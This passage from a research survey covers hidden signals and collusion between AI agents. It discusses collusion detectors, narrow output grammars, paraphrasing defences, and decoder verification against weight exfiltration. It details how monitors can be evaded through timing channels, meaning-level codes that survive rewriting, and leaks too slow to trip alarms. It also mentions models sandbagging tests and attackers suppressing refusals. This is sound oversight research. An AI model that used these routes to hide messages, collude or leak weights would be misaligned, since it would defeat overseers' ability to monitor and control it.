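Some hidden signals might be easier to find by examining the behavior of several models together. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers AI agents that bid for contracts on behalf of competing companies. A few of them could use the phrasing or timing of their bids to agree on who wins each round. Because the models belong to different companies, nobody can inspect them all, and a monitor sees only their messages, timing and tool use.

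The proposed detector tests whether agents' messages predict the outcome better than they should, and whether it matters which agent sent which message. It combines these tests with statistics on wording, timing and tool use. The alarm threshold is calibrated on groups of honest agents to keep false alarms at 1% or 0.1%. In the planned experiments, the colluding agents keep changing their code in response to the detector.

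This study, from August 2026, is so far only a design. Ghanem labels every number in its results as an illustrative placeholder to be replaced by measurements, so nobody yet knows how well the detector works. The theory is more solid. With divergence measured in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them), Ghanem shows that the share of signals caught is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

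For 0.1 bits and 1% false alarms, this bound allows a detection rate of up to 20%, a looser limit than the 9.8% from Cachin's inequality. Ghanem also predicts a rate of hidden communication below which no monitor can do better than chance. Such a threshold makes sense only for a fixed amount of observation, because any signal with nonzero divergence becomes detectable if it continues long enough.

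Other researchers look for the effects of collusion instead of its code. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of agents that assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. It measures how much worse the group's decisions are than they could have been, and it examines the agents' conversations. This can catch agents whose code nobody can read, but it may miss those whose collusion barely changes the outcome. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) trains classifiers on the agents' internal activations. Classifiers trained on agents told to collude only partly recognised collusion that arose on its own. They also require access to every model's internals, which competing companies are unlikely to give.

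### Narrowing the format

An overseer who can't detect a hidden signal can still reduce how much information it can carry by restricting the model to a narrow output grammar. The grammar caps the entropy of the cover, the ordinary output in which a signal could hide. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) confirms that this entropy limits how much any perfectly secure signal can carry.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this idea to agents that read emails and web pages, where a stranger may have planted instructions. Its system, FIDES, keeps the untrusted text away from the model that selects the agent's actions. That model can query a second, isolated model about the text, and constrained decoding forces the reply into a narrow format such as true or false. A security policy that stops free-text replies from influencing an important action can allow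 a true-or-false reply, because the planted text can pass at most one bit of information through it.

The limit follows from counting the possible replies, so it needs no experiment, but it applies to each reply separately. Thirty true/false replies can carry 30 bits, enough for a reliable signal, so the overseer also has to limit the total across replies. A grammar doesn't stop a model from signaling through timing. FIDES doesn't cover timing either, and it doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from the order in which an agent uses its tools.

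A narrow format also makes the model less useful. Nobody can get a summary of an email from a true/false field, and a model that must answer at once may fail even when the answer is short. *CRANE* (2025) proves that, under a sufficiently restrictive grammar, a language model can't solve certain problems that it could solve with room to work. One example is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. (The proof assumes that two classes of problems, known as TC⁰ and NL, are different.)

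The masking itself seems to hurt performance less than this might suggest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and attributed most of the apparent loss to differences in prompts and output formats. An overseer could therefore let the model reason freely, delete the reasoning and pass on only a short answer in a fixed format, so that few hidden bits reach the recipient.

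### Having a trusted model rewrite the text

If the recipient needs prose, the overseer can have another model paraphrase it. Roger and Greenblatt tested this by building the strongest codes they could, some of them with GPT-4, and having the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the texts. Under the right conditions, no code conveyed more than 3 bits per kilobyte (roughly 170 words of English) on average. To check whether rewriting made the answers worse, they had GPT-4 compare them with a standard set of answers, both before and after rewriting.

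The rewriting model has to be too weak to notice the code and preserve it, but good enough to keep the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt think this is feasible because rewriting an answer is usually easier than producing one. But at 3 bits per kilobyte, a 30-bit signal would still fit in about 1,700 words. In Shportko's test, rewriting reduced the colour code from about 39 bits per kilobyte to 14, and a reader could still identify the right colour in 54.8% of sentences, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

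Anwar and colleagues tried two rewriting prompts on the six codes in their loan summaries. The mild prompt asked for a standard style with every detail kept, while the aggressive one asked the model to disrupt any possible code. The table shows how often the trained receiver still made the right decision, where guessing would give 50%:

| Where the code lies | Before rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
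|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (two codes) | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording (two codes) | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning (two codes) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Mild rewriting fully removed only one of the six codes. Aggressive rewriting worked much better on codes in layout and wording, but it damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one case, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses. Neither prompt removed the codes carried by meaning, since a faithful rewriter has to preserve meaning. The researchers had planted all six codes through training, and codes that a model develops by itself may be less robust. But Ghanem cites earlier work in which hidden signals emerged from badly chosen rewards and could survive rewriting.

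A rewriter can also try to expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip reasoning so that the sentinel gained more from it, and penalized the model whenever the receiver's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap. But to train the model, they needed to know which question the hidden content would help answer.

### The attacker and the overseer do the same job

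An attacker who wants to suppress a refusal and an overseer who wants to suppress a hidden signal have the same task if they work only on the output. Each wants the content they asked for without anything the model has added for another reader, and neither has the key to any code the model might use. So they use the same tools. A template that leaves room for only one number stops a model from refusing in words or passing a long message to an accomplice. A rewriter that removes a refusal meant for a security company can also remove instructions meant for another AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier safety research on constrained decoding used it to enforce safety rules, and fewer studies used it to attack models.

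Publishing a better rewriter to help overseers therefore also helps attackers. Training creates a similar conflict. Teaching a model to alert the provider secretly may teach it a skill it can use against the provider, but training it never to hide anything removes a way for it to warn the provider when a grammar blocks every open refusal.

An overseer may suppress refusals by accident. If a company limits its model to numbers to prevent hidden messages, it could run into the problem from OpenAI's forum, where a zero in the `word_count` field might have been a refusal.

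Neither attackers nor overseers can use these tools to recover what a model has withheld. If a model answers a request for ransomware with a sorting routine, an attacker who rewrites the answer still has only a sorting routine. Likewise, if a model deliberately does poorly on a test of its abilities, an overseer can't recover the better work by rewriting the output, because the output doesn't contain it.

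### A shared key or a separate channel

A secret key can help the provider detect signals that an attacker would miss, as long as published weights don't expose the key. If a model marked its refusals with a 30-bit pattern that looks random without the key, the provider could recognise the pattern with almost no false alarms. For an attacker without the key, the divergence between marked and ordinary outputs could still be close to zero, and Cachin's limit on detection would apply in full.

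An attacker can still destroy the mark by rewriting the text, even without knowing whether the text contains one. The key also helps the provider read only the code that the provider designed. If the model invents another code, the provider has to detect it without a key, as the warden does.

A reporting channel outside the output separates the two jobs more completely. The refusal fields described earlier are a simple version, and the provider knows that the reports in them are genuine. With such a field, the provider can suppress hidden signals by rewriting the answer or forcing it into a narrow format, without also silencing an honest refusal.

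The reporting field could carry hidden messages if it accepts free text. A provider could limit it to eight fixed reasons for refusing, so each report would carry at most 3 bits. The model could still send hidden messages by choosing which requests to refuse, but it would have to withhold useful answers to do so, and an overseer could check whether its refusals made sense.

### Who controls the decoder

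An overseer who controls the decoding software can have what is usually missing, a reference output to compare against. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who has taken over a provider's server and hides the model's weights in ordinary replies. A starting value, called a seed, determines all the random numbers a sampler uses. If the provider sets the seed, a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check whether each token is the one the sampler should have chosen.

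The check is imperfect because rounding differs slightly between computers, which sometimes changes a token. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the information the replies could otherwise carry. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

That delay matters for leaking a large file but not for sending a 30-bit refusal. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a method meant to catch slower leaks by combining evidence across replies. Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one token that differed from the repeat calculation, so a single difference is weak evidence of a leak. A difference is more suspicious when the expected token scored far higher than the next most likely one, because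 a rounding error is then unlikely to explain it.

Their monitor starts with a score of 1, raises it after suspicious replies, lowers it after others, and triggers an alarm if it reaches 200. On honest traffic the score isn't expected to grow, so it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing for calibration errors, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided the traffic stays similar to the honest traffic used for calibration.

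When the intruder didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. It raised no false alarms, but it failed to detect some signals of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, a 30-bit message needs only about 1,000 tokens, so it could get through long before the monitor raised an alarm.

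All of this applies to signals that someone adds by tampering with the sampler. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against a model that leaks information as its intended behaviour. If the model has learned to begin with a certain sentence as a code, the trusted computer will calculate the same sentence and flag nothing.

Control of the decoder therefore helps whichever side has it, but only partly against the model itself.
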